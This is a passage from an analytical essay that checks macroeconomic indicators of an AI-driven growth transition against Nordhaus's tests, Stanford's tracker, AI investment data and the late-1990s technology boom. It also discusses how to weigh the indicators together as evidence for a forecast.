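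Output growth is the average of growth in effective machinery and growth in labour, weighted by their shares of income. If machinery grows by 12 percent a year and labour not at all, output grows by 4.8 percent when capital's share is 40 percent and by 9.6 percent when it is 80 percent. Faster growth also allows more investment in machines. With σ above 1, growth therefore keeps accelerating even if technology improves at a constant rate. With σ below 1, growth slows towards the growth rate of labour, however much computers improve.

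Even with σ above 1, the acceleration can take a long time. Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25, a constant workforce and machines that improve by 10 percent a year, and growth rose sharply only after about 70 years. Growth passed 20 percent roughly when capital's share reached 80 percent. By the formula, effective machinery per worker must double about 13 times to raise that share from 40 to 80 percent.

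### The six tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates cluster around 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
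| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has slowly fallen since 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and research make up more of the capital stock | Their share has risen, mainly because of software and research | Positive |
| Productivity growth that the statistics miss shows up in other industries | No general acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

The most important condition, σ above 1, is also the hardest to check. Published estimates range from about 0.7 to 1.25. Nordhaus's simplest estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technology favoured machines and workers equally, but 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. Past estimates are also based on machines that could calculate and follow fixed routines. An AI that could do most other work would change σ, and Nordhaus accepts that there is no reason for it to stay constant.

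The test for hidden productivity growth addresses a claim from Silicon Valley that statisticians overlook most of what computers contribute. If statisticians underestimate how much computers have improved, an airline that buys these computers will seem to produce more flights from the same inputs. Measured productivity growth should therefore have accelerated in airlines and other industries that use computers, but it did not.

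This check does not cover what consumers buy directly, which Nordhaus puts at 2.5 percent of GDP. He calculates that missing 10 percentage points of yearly productivity growth there would lower the national figure by 0.025 points. This looks like a slip, since 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points. An error of 0.25 points would matter for ordinary productivity statistics but could not hide a growth transition.

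Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests. Capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years, and the test based on information capital gave a date more than a century away. Newer data barely change the first date. Labour's share of output in American business outside farming fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That leaves 47 percent for capital. This is more than the third that growth models usually assume, because it counts all income other than pay, including the money that replaces worn-out equipment. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in 70 years.

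The economist Robin Hanson replied to the 2015 version in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. He agrees that Nordhaus's model is inconsistent with the data, and counts four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign. But he points out that many other models of a singularity are possible, and asks whether anyone can find another simple one that fits the data better.

Hanson's objection limits what the tests can rule out. In Nordhaus's model, machines improve gradually while σ stays the same, so capital's share climbs for decades before growth explodes, and he expects a singularity to "flash warning signals". If AI instead learned within a few years to do work that machines could not do at all, capital's share might look normal until shortly before growth accelerated. The tests are good evidence that no slow transition was far advanced by 2015, but they provide little evidence about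 a sudden one.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a similar set of tests every month in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), also called the Transformation Tracker. The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six indicators, those on productivity, capital's share and information capital, and adds others, including interest rates and energy use. The edition of 1 July 2026 covers twelve series.

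The researchers fit a straight trend line to each series up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997. Actual values often stay above or below the line for several years, which means the errors are autocorrelated. Their model accounts for this persistence, since otherwise an ordinary run of high values would look like a change in the economy.

They then use the model to simulate many artificial histories, fit a new line to each, and simulate the years after 2019. This gives a range of values to expect if nothing new has happened. They compare the average of the latest year of data with the same average in the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

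| Evidence | Indicators in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | 10-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity and in total factor productivity; capital's share of the supply chain in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy use |
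| Contradictory | None |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain. Overall, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence" of transformation. In its June edition, the Lab still classified the interest rate as neutral, again noting that rates were high but not decisively outside their historical range. A little new data can move a series near the 80th percentile into a different category.

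Of the twelve indicators, the electronics indicator comes closest to measuring whether machines can make more machines. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. For example, if a chip factory pays half of its revenue to suppliers, and capital receives 60 percent of the income in the factory and 30 percent in its suppliers, capital's share of the whole chain is 45 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines make electronics, and everything electronics require, without paid human work. The actual share is flat or falling slightly. Higher profits for chip makers could raise the share on their own, so the lack of a rise is more informative than a rise would be.

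### What six positive readings are worth

Six of the twelve indicators are at or above the 80th percentile, compared with the 2.4 that would be expected by chance. If the indicators were independent, chance would produce six or more only about 2 percent of the time, and two or more strong readings about 12 percent of the time.

But the indicators are not independent. Productivity growth is part of output growth, electricity is part of energy use, and three indicators describe how much of the capital stock consists of computers, software and research. Suppose the twelve indicators formed four groups of three, and the indicators in each group always moved together. Two groups passing would then be enough to produce six positive readings, which would happen by chance 18 percent of the time. The real correlations are weaker, so the true figure probably lies between 2 and 18 percent.

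The more serious problem is that a steady old trend can count as new evidence. Stanford keeps the expected range centred on the trend line's 2010 value instead of extending the line. A share that has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997, and normally deviates from that trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, would pass the 95th percentile in about 2021 just by staying on trend, and would count as strong evidence from then on.

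Stanford chose this rule partly so that lasting trends would count. That makes some sense, because capital's share would keep rising in a transition. But it would also keep rising if whatever raised it before 2010 continued, so the reading has a likelihood ratio not far from 1. Stanford notes that both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends. Both indicators also closely resemble the two tests that Nordhaus counted as positive in 2015, years before ChatGPT.

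Two of the mild readings are more recent. Information equipment again makes up as large a share of business equipment as it did in the early 2000s, and software's share of investment has risen since the pandemic. Spending on data centres would produce both changes even if the data centres never replaced any workers.

### Why Stanford dropped the capital-to-output ratio

Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output before a singularity. Stanford leaves this test out because the ratio of capital to output could move either way.

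The two economies described at the beginning show why. While production still needs workers, eight units of capital yield 2.3 units of output, a capital-output ratio of about 3.5. If a country builds data centres and robots before they can replace many people, its ratio would therefore rise. Once machines can do everything, the same eight units of capital yield eight units of output, and the ratio falls to 1. If the machines then become twice as productive, it falls to one half.

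Nordhaus's expectation depends on measuring capital by what it can do, so that a computer twice as fast counts as two. Official statisticians try to adjust for quality this way, but no one can be sure how well they succeed with AI chips. So neither a rising nor a falling ratio would be useful evidence by itself.

(Nordhaus also expects real interest rates to fall to zero as growth accelerates, whereas Stanford counts a rise as evidence. This seems to conflict with his own model, in which each machine produces more and more.)

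### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies invest based on what they expect, so investment might reveal a coming acceleration before output does. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much growth would justify the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending, billions of dollars | Compared with US GDP |
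|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The companies spend some of this abroad, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced worn-out AI equipment. If a quarter of this equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it ($155 billion / 0.25). In their model, an unexpected advance before 2024 then multiplied the productivity of AI capital by a factor B. The amount of capital companies want rises in proportion to its productivity, and they invest until the last dollar earns just the required return, which the paper sets at 15 percent a year after inflation.

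The companies therefore expand their equipment to 620 × B and afterwards replace a quarter of it each year. From 2024 to 2027 they spend

155 + 620 × (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × B

Setting this equal to the table's $2,452 billion gives a B of about 2.7. If productivity had risen by less, the companies would be losing money on their investments. But AI made up only about 3 percent of output beforehand, so this jump adds about 5 percent to GDP.

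#### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

These gains come on top of ordinary growth. In the moderate scenario, AI adds about 0.8 points a year over seven years, which is valuable but not a growth transition. In the singularity scenario it adds nearly 7 points a year, enough to multiply the usual growth rate for a while. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of about 40 percent for this scenario, but the abstract and the detailed results give 58.)

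Only the moderate scenario comes from the spending data. The 50 percent chances represent complete uncertainty, and the assumption that further jumps would be as large as the first is just as arbitrary. That assumption strongly affects the result, because the gain in GDP is roughly AI's original share of output multiplied by (B^n − 1), where n is the total number of jumps.

B depends on how much of the spending in 2022 was for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. If half of the five companies' spending in 2022 had nothing to do with AI and has continued at the same level since, B is 4.4 instead of 2.7. The moderate gain stays at about 5 percent, because the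 AI sector started out half as large, but the gain in the singularity scenario more than doubles, to about 130 percent.

The estimate for 2027 makes up 44 percent of the four-year total, and no company had issued formal guidance for that year. Even if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, B would still be about 2.4.

#### The 4 percent chance of a boom

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of another boom after 2030. Companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends of about 1 percent of their share price in May 2026. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A boom raises productivity by 169 percent (a factor of about 2.7), so a yearly chance of 7 / 169, or about 4 percent, would produce that growth on average. This implies a 56 percent chance of at least one more boom within twenty years.

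This is the weakest number in the paper, because it rests on the assumption that all expected dividend growth comes from AI. If dividends would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, the chance of a boom falls to 3 percent. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back their own shares. If buybacks are as large as dividends, expected growth is lower still, and the chance falls to a little over 2 percent. The 8 percent return is also an assumption. If investors accept a lower return, less growth is needed to justify today's prices.

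#### Whether the companies are right

The calculation measures what managers seem to believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter discuss a possible bubble, in which the expected productivity never arrives and the companies lose money on their investments. They also note that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may invest as if it will win. Total investment would then exceed what the technology justifies, even if AI works well.

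To see how much this matters, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it invested only for itself. B ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. They take this as reassurance that the implied jump is large for every company. But the five companies buy similar equipment and sell similar services, so the threefold difference suggests that the method also picks up their different starting points and their hopes of taking customers from one another.

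Spending plans have risen further since the paper. Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026) puts Amazon's plan for 2026 at about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) puts Alphabet's at $195 to $205 billion. Substituting these figures raises the 2026 total from $755 billion to about $795 billion but leaves B at 2.7.

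### A build-out without broad displacement

Investment is part of GDP, so a data centre boom raises growth before the data centres produce anything. The increase in GDP is smaller than the total spending because the United States imports much of the equipment. If a company spends $100 billion on servers and $70 billion of that goes to foreign manufacturers, American GDP rises by only $30 billion.

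Soto and colleagues try to correct for this. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to GDP growth, then subtract an estimate of the net imports of computers and parts that went into investment. The remaining contribution was meaningful from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but it varied a lot between quarters because imports offset much of the investment whenever they rose sharply.

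The method is imperfect, as the researchers acknowledge. Its categories include ordinary office software and power lines for factories unrelated to AI, but omit the networking equipment in data centres. Trade statistics also do not record whether an imported computer goes to a household or a data centre, so the researchers estimate the split from overall imports of consumer and capital goods.

Soto and colleagues compare industries by how much of their work AI could affect, to see whether AI is raising productivity as well as investment. Productivity grows faster in highly exposed industries, such as information, finance and professional services, than in less exposed ones, such as construction and transport. But this was already true before the AI boom, and the trends have stayed fairly consistent. A widening gap in growth would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity. Soto and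 colleagues conclude that the economy is in a build-out phase and that AI has not yet begun to displace workers broadly.

In payroll data from 25,000 American firms up to April 2026, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1 percent a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). If machines were replacing labour in most production, employment in the most exposed occupations should be falling. It has fallen for workers aged 22 to 25, by 3.8 percent a year, while growing by 2.0 percent a year for the same age group in the least exposed occupations. But this age group made up only 7.4 percent of employment in the sample.

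#### Productivity in late 2026

The latest productivity figures are good but not extraordinary. The Tribune reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Figures for a single quarter are unreliable, though, and the same release revised the previous quarter's growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Over a full year, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

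Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. If yearly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, an average over almost seven years has a standard error of nearly 0.6 percentage points, so chance could explain the improvement. Part of the improvement also came before companies used generative AI. Even if all of it is real and due to AI, 2.2 percent is still far below several times the usual rate.

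The record low in labour's share could have a cause other than automation. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, while hourly pay rose only 1.0 percent after inflation. If companies' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, that difference alone would lower labour's share by about 0.6 percentage points. Automation could cause such a gap, but so could expensive oil, which raises both consumer prices and oil companies' profits.

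## The United States in the late 1990s: the same indicators in an earlier technology boom

An indicator gives a false alarm when it moves as it would in a growth transition but no transition follows. The late-1990s boom in computers, telecommunications and the internet is the best recent period to look for them. American productivity growth roughly doubled for some years, companies invested heavily in new equipment, and many people believed that the economy had changed permanently. Several of today's data series already existed, so we can ask what someone would have concluded from them in early 2000, when technology shares peaked.

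### Faster productivity growth, for a while

Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, estimates that output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year during the boom, compared with 1.7 percent before it. He says the faster growth lasted about eight years and left output per hour 14 percent above the old trend, although at those rates a 14 percent gain takes seven years. Growth then returned to its old rate, but output per hour stayed above the old trend. Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, finds a similar reversal, with business productivity growth falling from 3.2 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3 percent between 2004 and 2015.

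The official figures published in late 1996 did not show that the productivity boom had begun, and anyone relying on them would have concluded that computers were achieving very little. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first estimates showed productivity growth slowing from 3.4 percent in the year ending in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. Revised data show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent.

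By early 2000 the acceleration was easier to see, and an observer would have been right to conclude that growth had sped up. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a rise of 1.9 points can be distinguished from chance after about two and a half years. But such a test cannot show how long faster growth will last, and in this case it lasted only a few more years.

Productivity grew fastest after the investment boom had ended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in 2005* (2006) reports growth of 2.5 percent a year from 1995 to 2001 and 3.7 percent a year from 2001 to 2004. Companies may have needed time to learn how to use their new equipment, as the productivity J-curve suggests. They were also cutting staff. In 2003 hours worked fell by 0.6 percent while output rose by 3.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

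Waiting for more evidence would have made the false alarm worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Multifactor Productivity Trends, 2003 and 2004* (2006) reports that output per combined unit of labour and capital grew by 2.8 percent in 2003 and 2.9 percent in 2004, the fastest since the series began in 1987. Those figures came out in March 2006, when the slowdown had probably already begun.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of technology, which may help explain why some accelerations end. A technology like the light bulb adds to productivity growth only while people are adopting it. The effect of one like the electric dynamo lasts longer because it keeps leading to new products and new ways of organising work. The paper argues that generative AI belongs with the dynamo, and also with inventions like the microscope that make research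 more efficient. But its list of technologies like the dynamo also includes the computer and the internet, whose boost to growth faded within a decade, so putting AI in the same group gives little reason to expect a lasting acceleration.

### Real yields rose, then fell too soon

The Treasury first sold inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) in January 1997, so there is no market real yield from before the boom and no way to tell whether yields rose ahead of productivity. The first 10-year issue yielded about 3.4 percent. On 12 January 2000 the Treasury sold 10-year TIPS at 4.338 percent, according to *Question* (2023) on Tipswatch, a website about these bonds. The first 30-year issue, in April 1998, yielded about 3.7 percent. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the 30-year yield was 3.465 percent by October 2001.

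The 10-year yield rose by about 0.9 percentage points in three years. In the survey data that Chow and his co-authors used, yields rise by about half a point for each point of expected growth, so a 0.9-point rise would mean investors expected about 1.8 points of extra growth. This is almost exactly the acceleration that Klein measures. An observer in early 2000 could easily have taken the rise as a sign that investors expected the boom to last, although the Federal Reserve was also raising interest rates.

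Later events are harder to reconcile with the theory. The table combines early productivity estimates with yearly averages from FRED's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*, which covers TIPS with more than ten years to maturity.

| Year | Growth in output per hour | Average yield on long TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | – | 3.96% |
| 2001 | – | 3.47% |
| 2002 | 4.4% | 3.13% |
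| 2003 | 4.4% | 2.54% |
| 2004 | 4.1% | 2.21% |
| 2005 | 2.7% | 1.93% |

(The Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised average growth for 2001 to 2004 from 4.3 to 3.7 percent, which does not change the pattern.)

Real yields halved during the years of fastest productivity growth. They more likely fell for reasons such as the Federal Reserve cutting its main rate from 6.5 to 1 percent after the share boom ended than because investors foresaw the productivity slowdown. Forecasters in general did not foresee it. In its 2004 outlook, the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, expected productivity to grow by 2.25 percent a year until 2025, and by 1.82 percent in its low case. Growth up to 2015 was lower than either.

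#### A small and unfamiliar market

Early TIPS yields may also have been high because few investors wanted the bonds. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS auction could snag highest real yield in nearly 24 years* (2025) describes them as "very new and little understood", and according to *Empirical TIPS*, the Treasury had issued only twelve by the third quarter of 2003. If buyers wanted extra yield because TIPS were hard to sell, part of the fall in yields after 2000 came from the expansion of the TIPS market and was unrelated to economic growth.

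Ordinary Treasury bonds provide a rough check on how much the unfamiliarity of TIPS raised their yields. In January 2000 the 10-year Treasury yielded 6.74 percent and inflation was 2.7 percent, which leaves a real yield of about 4.0 percent if investors expected inflation to stay the same. That is only 0.3 points below the TIPS yield, so unfamiliarity probably explains a few tenths of a point, but not why real yields were so high.

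The most convenient official series for real yields begin too late to cover the late 1990s. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* starts in January 2003, at 2.29 percent, and the 30-year series starts in 2010. A 30-year real yield of almost 3 percent, as in August 2026, looks unprecedented in the 30-year series but would have been low in 2000.

### Service prices, computers and equipment

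Services kept getting more expensive relative to goods from 1995 to 2005, as the Baumol effect predicts, so service prices did not falsely signal a growth transition. In the consumer price index, prices of services other than energy rose about 3 percent a year over that period. Prices of goods other than food and energy rose less than 1 percent a year until 2000 and were slightly lower in 2005 than in 2000.

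Hourly earnings grew by almost 4 percent a year in the late 1990s, so services became less than 1 percent cheaper each year relative to wages, much as in Baumol's example. An observer looking at relative prices in early 2000 would have correctly concluded that machines were not taking over service work on a large scale. Someone looking only at inflation might have been less sure, because core inflation drifted down in 1996 and 1997 even as unemployment fell.

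No series for robot task costs covers the period, so computer prices serve as a substitute. Official quality-adjusted computer prices fell by roughly 15 percent a year in the early 1990s and about twice as fast in the late 1990s, at about the same time as productivity growth rose. In early 2000, the faster price decline would have looked like good evidence of a lasting acceleration, since it came from real technical progress in chipmaking.

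Companies bought many more computers as prices fell, but most of the machines still needed a person to operate them, like a robot that needs a supervisor. The full cost of processing an insurance claim or answering a customer's call, including wages, would therefore have fallen much more slowly than the price of the computer.

Investment in computers, software and communications equipment was another false alarm. In the national accounts of the time, it rose by about three-quarters between 1995 and 2000, but it did so alongside productivity and therefore gave little advance warning that productivity growth would accelerate. It then fell by about 15 percent in two years, while productivity growth increased. Investment booms are therefore a poor guide to whether growth has changed permanently, or to whether a technology has failed once the boom ends.

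### The gas turbine queue

Gas turbines are the best substitute for transformers in this period because more figures exist on their orders and waiting times. Demand rose sharply in 1997 and 1998, again at about the same time as productivity. *Footnote to History* (Jaeger and Owen, 2011) recalls that yearly turbine sales passed 60 gigawatts, compared with a peak of 9 or 10 in the mid-1980s. Manufacturers rationed their factory space and made customers pay non-refundable deposits to reserve it.

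Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Benchmarks* (2000) reports that some analysts warned in July 2000 that a turbine ordered then would not arrive until 2004. It also cautions that this wait was misleading, because the consulting firm RDI found that a developer with permits for a power plant could usually find a partner with plenty of turbines. Some companies had evidently reserved more than they could use themselves.

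Plans for new power plants also far outpaced demand. According to Sansom and Schaal's *Why it happened?*, developers had been planning to add 380,000 megawatts to an existing 750,000, an increase of 51 percent in an industry growing by 2 or 3 percent a year. At those rates, demand would have taken 14 to 21 years to catch up. Forecast International's *The Gas Turbine-Powered Electrical Power Generation Market* still predicted that world production would rise from about 1,200 machines in 2000 to 2,075 in 2006.

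#### How the queue disappeared

GE, then the largest manufacturer of power plant turbines, left a good record of the collapse.

| Date | What GE reported |
|---|---|
| December 2001 | Its 20 largest customers, with 70 percent of demand, had asked to reschedule deliveries |
| January 2002 | "Record demand" and a backlog of $28.9 billion, up 15 percent |
| April 2002 | Record demand for gas turbines |
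| July 2002 | US turbine orders and shipments expected to fall by 80 percent or more in two years, and 2,500 jobs cut |
| End of 2002 | Backlog of $16.7 billion |

The first row comes from Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001), and the others come from GE's announcements and accounts. Customers were already trying to delay their turbines when GE reported the record backlog. Sansom and Schaal write that developers dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity within six months of October 2001, when regulators announced an investigation of the energy company Enron.

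Dividing the backlog by yearly sales, as with the transformer manufacturers, gives a queue of about 74 weeks at the end of 2001 and 38 weeks a year later. These figures cover the whole power business, including services, so the queue for turbines alone could have shortened more. Customers had ordered too much despite deposits and cancellation fees, and the cancellation fees added $0.9 billion to GE's profit in 2002 after costs.

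New power plants kept opening long after orders fell. Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* puts new American capacity at 77,100 megawatts in 2002 and 20,003 in 2005. The EIA concludes that the construction boom created excess capacity.

The gas turbine queue of early 2000 reflected a real physical expansion, but one that had little to do with computers. The EIA attributes the preference for gas plants to low capital costs, short construction times and plentiful gas. Platt, in *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, traces the end of the boom to high gas prices, the California electricity crisis, Enron, too many plants in some regions and the withdrawal of credit. This makes today's turbine queue weaker evidence of AI-driven growth, since Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, ranks 2025 orders second only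 to those of the early 2000s.

### Whether real interest rates had to rise

Economists still disagree about what the boom implies for interest rates, and the dispute matters for the Federal Reserve in 2026. In 1996 Alan Greenspan persuaded the other members of its rate-setting committee to leave rates at 5.25 percent, although a substantial minority wanted to raise them. He thought that information technology had increased what the economy could produce, and that fear of losing their jobs to automation kept workers from demanding large raises. Unemployment fell to 4.7 percent by December 1997, and core inflation did not rise. Kevin Warsh bases his case for low rates on this precedent.

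The precedent is weaker than it sounds because Greenspan avoided raising interest rates in 1996 but did not cut them as inflation fell. According to the St. Louis Fed, the real policy rate therefore rose to around 3 percent in 1997, well above its 2026 level.

Klein goes further and argues that even these rates were probably too low. If a new technology raises the return that companies expect on investment while borrowing stays cheap, they will all try to invest at once. In his view, this made the investment boom unsustainable and contributed to the later housing bubble. Higher real rates would have spread the investment over more years. Achieving this could require higher nominal rates even if technology lowers inflation. If expected inflation falls by half a point but the real rate has to rise by one point, the nominal rate should rise by half a point. Connolly (2026) similarly criticizes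 both Greenspan and Warsh, arguing that real interest rates need to move with the returns investors expect.

According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee thinks a surprise rise in productivity, as in 1995, leaves room for lower rates because supply grows before anyone spends the gains. He thinks rates may need to rise when people expect the boom to continue, as in 1999, because they spend in advance. The Federal Reserve's discussions support this view, since by 1999 and 2000 its officials were increasingly worried about spending by people whose technology shares had soared.

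PIMCO, by contrast, finds little evidence that faster productivity growth raises the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Data from the 1990s boom are inconclusive because the result depends on the end date chosen. Real yields and productivity growth rose together until 2000, but from 2001 to 2004 real yields fell while productivity grew even faster. Klein's argument may still be right about what the Federal Reserve should have done, but that is a separate question from what can be inferred from yields about future growth.

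### How much one boom can teach

In the late 1990s, real yields above 4 percent, an investment boom and a four-year wait for power equipment all occurred without a growth transition. If this leads someone to raise their estimate of the chance that interest rates rise without a transition from 20 percent, as in the earlier example, to 30 percent, the likelihood ratio of a rise falls from 3 to 2. One episode is not enough to estimate that chance precisely.

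The comparison also doesn't show how the indicators would behave if machines replaced workers. Computers took over some calculations and office routines, but employers kept hiring, and the bottlenecks in care, repairs and construction remained. If AI could remove those bottlenecks, service prices should fall relative to wages much faster than they did in the 1990s. Service prices are therefore better for distinguishing that case from a 1990s-style boom than investment or equipment orders, which rise early in both.

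## Reading the indicators together as tests of a forecast

In early 2000, every series except service prices seemed to point to a lasting acceleration in growth, so an observer who counted them would have wrongly expected one. Counting gives each series the same weight, although some measure automation more directly than others and several can move for the same reason.

The table compares the four series, and adds output per hour and capital's share of income as the main tests from the national accounts.

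| Series | What it observes | Early in a transition | Late in a transition | Main rival cause | Timing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long real yields | What investors expect | Rise, but fall in some models | High, unless saving soars | Monetary policy, deficits | Years ahead, if investors foresee the transition | Daily market prices |
| Service prices relative to wages | What labour-heavy work costs | Slow fall, as usual | Fast fall, year after year | Regulated fees, unmeasured quality | Months or years after automation | Good for the whole index, weak for single services |
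| Transformer lead times | Orders compared with factory capacity | Longer | Shorter, with far higher deliveries | Renewable energy, replacements, duplicate orders | Two or three years before the equipment is in use | Manufacturers' quotes in a private survey |
| Robot task costs | Whether a machine undercuts a worker | May rise relative to human labour | Far below wages for most tasks | Cheap remote operators | Shortly before firms replace workers | No regular series |
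| Output per hour, capital's share | Production and income already recorded | Little change | Sharp rise | Business cycle, oil prices | Months late, then revised | Long official series |

### Faults the series share

For most of these series, the expected direction depends on the stage of the transition. Someone who believes the forecast can therefore explain a shorter transformer queue in 2029 as automated factories catching up with demand, or a longer one as the start of the build-out. But an observation can support a forecast only if the opposite observation would have counted against it. A second measurement that identifies the stage, such as transformer deliveries, determines which way the queue should move if the forecast is right.

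Service prices have a similar problem at the end of the transition. In some models, wages collapse once machines can do everything, so service prices could rise relative to wages even though machines do the work and services have become cheap.

Several series also depend on what people expect. Investors set yields, and developers order transformers for data centres they expect to be profitable. Both groups talk to one another and read the same news, so they can be wrong together, as the buyers of gas turbines were in 2001. Service prices and robot task costs depend less on expectations, so they deserve more weight.

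The third fault is that the indicators can share a cause. A single data centre boom can raise yields, lengthen the transformer queue, increase computers' share of business equipment and make services look cheaper relative to goods.

### Combining the evidence

Likelihood ratios let a forecaster combine series of different quality. If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply. Suppose someone gives a transition a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then makes four observations. The ratios in this example are hypothetical.

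| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far | Probability so far, leaving out yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% | 10% |
| Real yields rise | 1.5 | 14% | 10% |
| Transformer queue lengthens | 2 | 25% | 18% |
| Services get no cheaper than usual relative to wages | 0.8 | 21% | 15% |
| Robot task costs fall | 1.5 | 29% | 21% |

The four ratios multiply to 3.6, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3.6 to 9, a probability of 29 percent. Without the ratio for yields, the product is 2.4 and the probability is 21 percent.

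Leaving out yields is right if yields and the transformer queue both reflect the same data centre boom. Suppose such a boom happens in 80 percent of cases with a transition and 40 percent of cases without one, and the queue lengthens in every boom and at no other time. The queue then has a ratio of 2. Suppose also that yields rise in 70 percent of cases with a boom and 20 percent of cases without one. They then rise in 60 percent of cases with a transition and 40 percent without, a ratio of 1.5. Both indicators rise in 56 percent of cases with a transition (0.8 × 0.7) and 28 percent without (0.4 × 0.7). The joint ratio is therefore 2, rather than the 3 obtained by multiplying the separate ratios, because a longer queue already shows that there is a boom and yields add no further evidence of a transition.

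Yields probably also respond a little to expected growth, so the right answer would be between 21 and 29 percent. The ratios are uncertain too. If the true ratio for robots is between 1 and 2, the 21 percent figure could be anywhere from 15 to 26 percent.

A combined ratio of 2.4 would not settle an argument, since it raises a probability of 1 percent to only 2.4 percent and a probability of 50 percent to 71 percent. Moving from 10 to 90 percent takes a combined ratio of 81, which would require four independent series with a ratio of 3 each. None of the four series has shown a ratio that high.

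### What a forecast has to state

Many well-known forecasts of fast growth are too vague for any data series to test. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes several. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Because he wrote "could", growth of 2 percent would not contradict him. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop takes this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but an economy that doubles every seven years grows by only about 10 percent a year.

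A testable forecast has to specify how much growth to expect, and it should be clear whether the figure is an average or a peak. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh as forecasting growth of 18 percent a year. Cunningham's essay on the Curve conference cites the same paper as forecasting that output will triple in 15 years, which is an average of less than 8 percent a year. The 18 percent is presumably the rate near full automation. Someone checking the forecast after ten years could judge it right or wrong depending on which number they used.

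The forecast also needs to specify a date and a place. The four series use mostly US data, and a robot boom in China might have little effect on US service prices.

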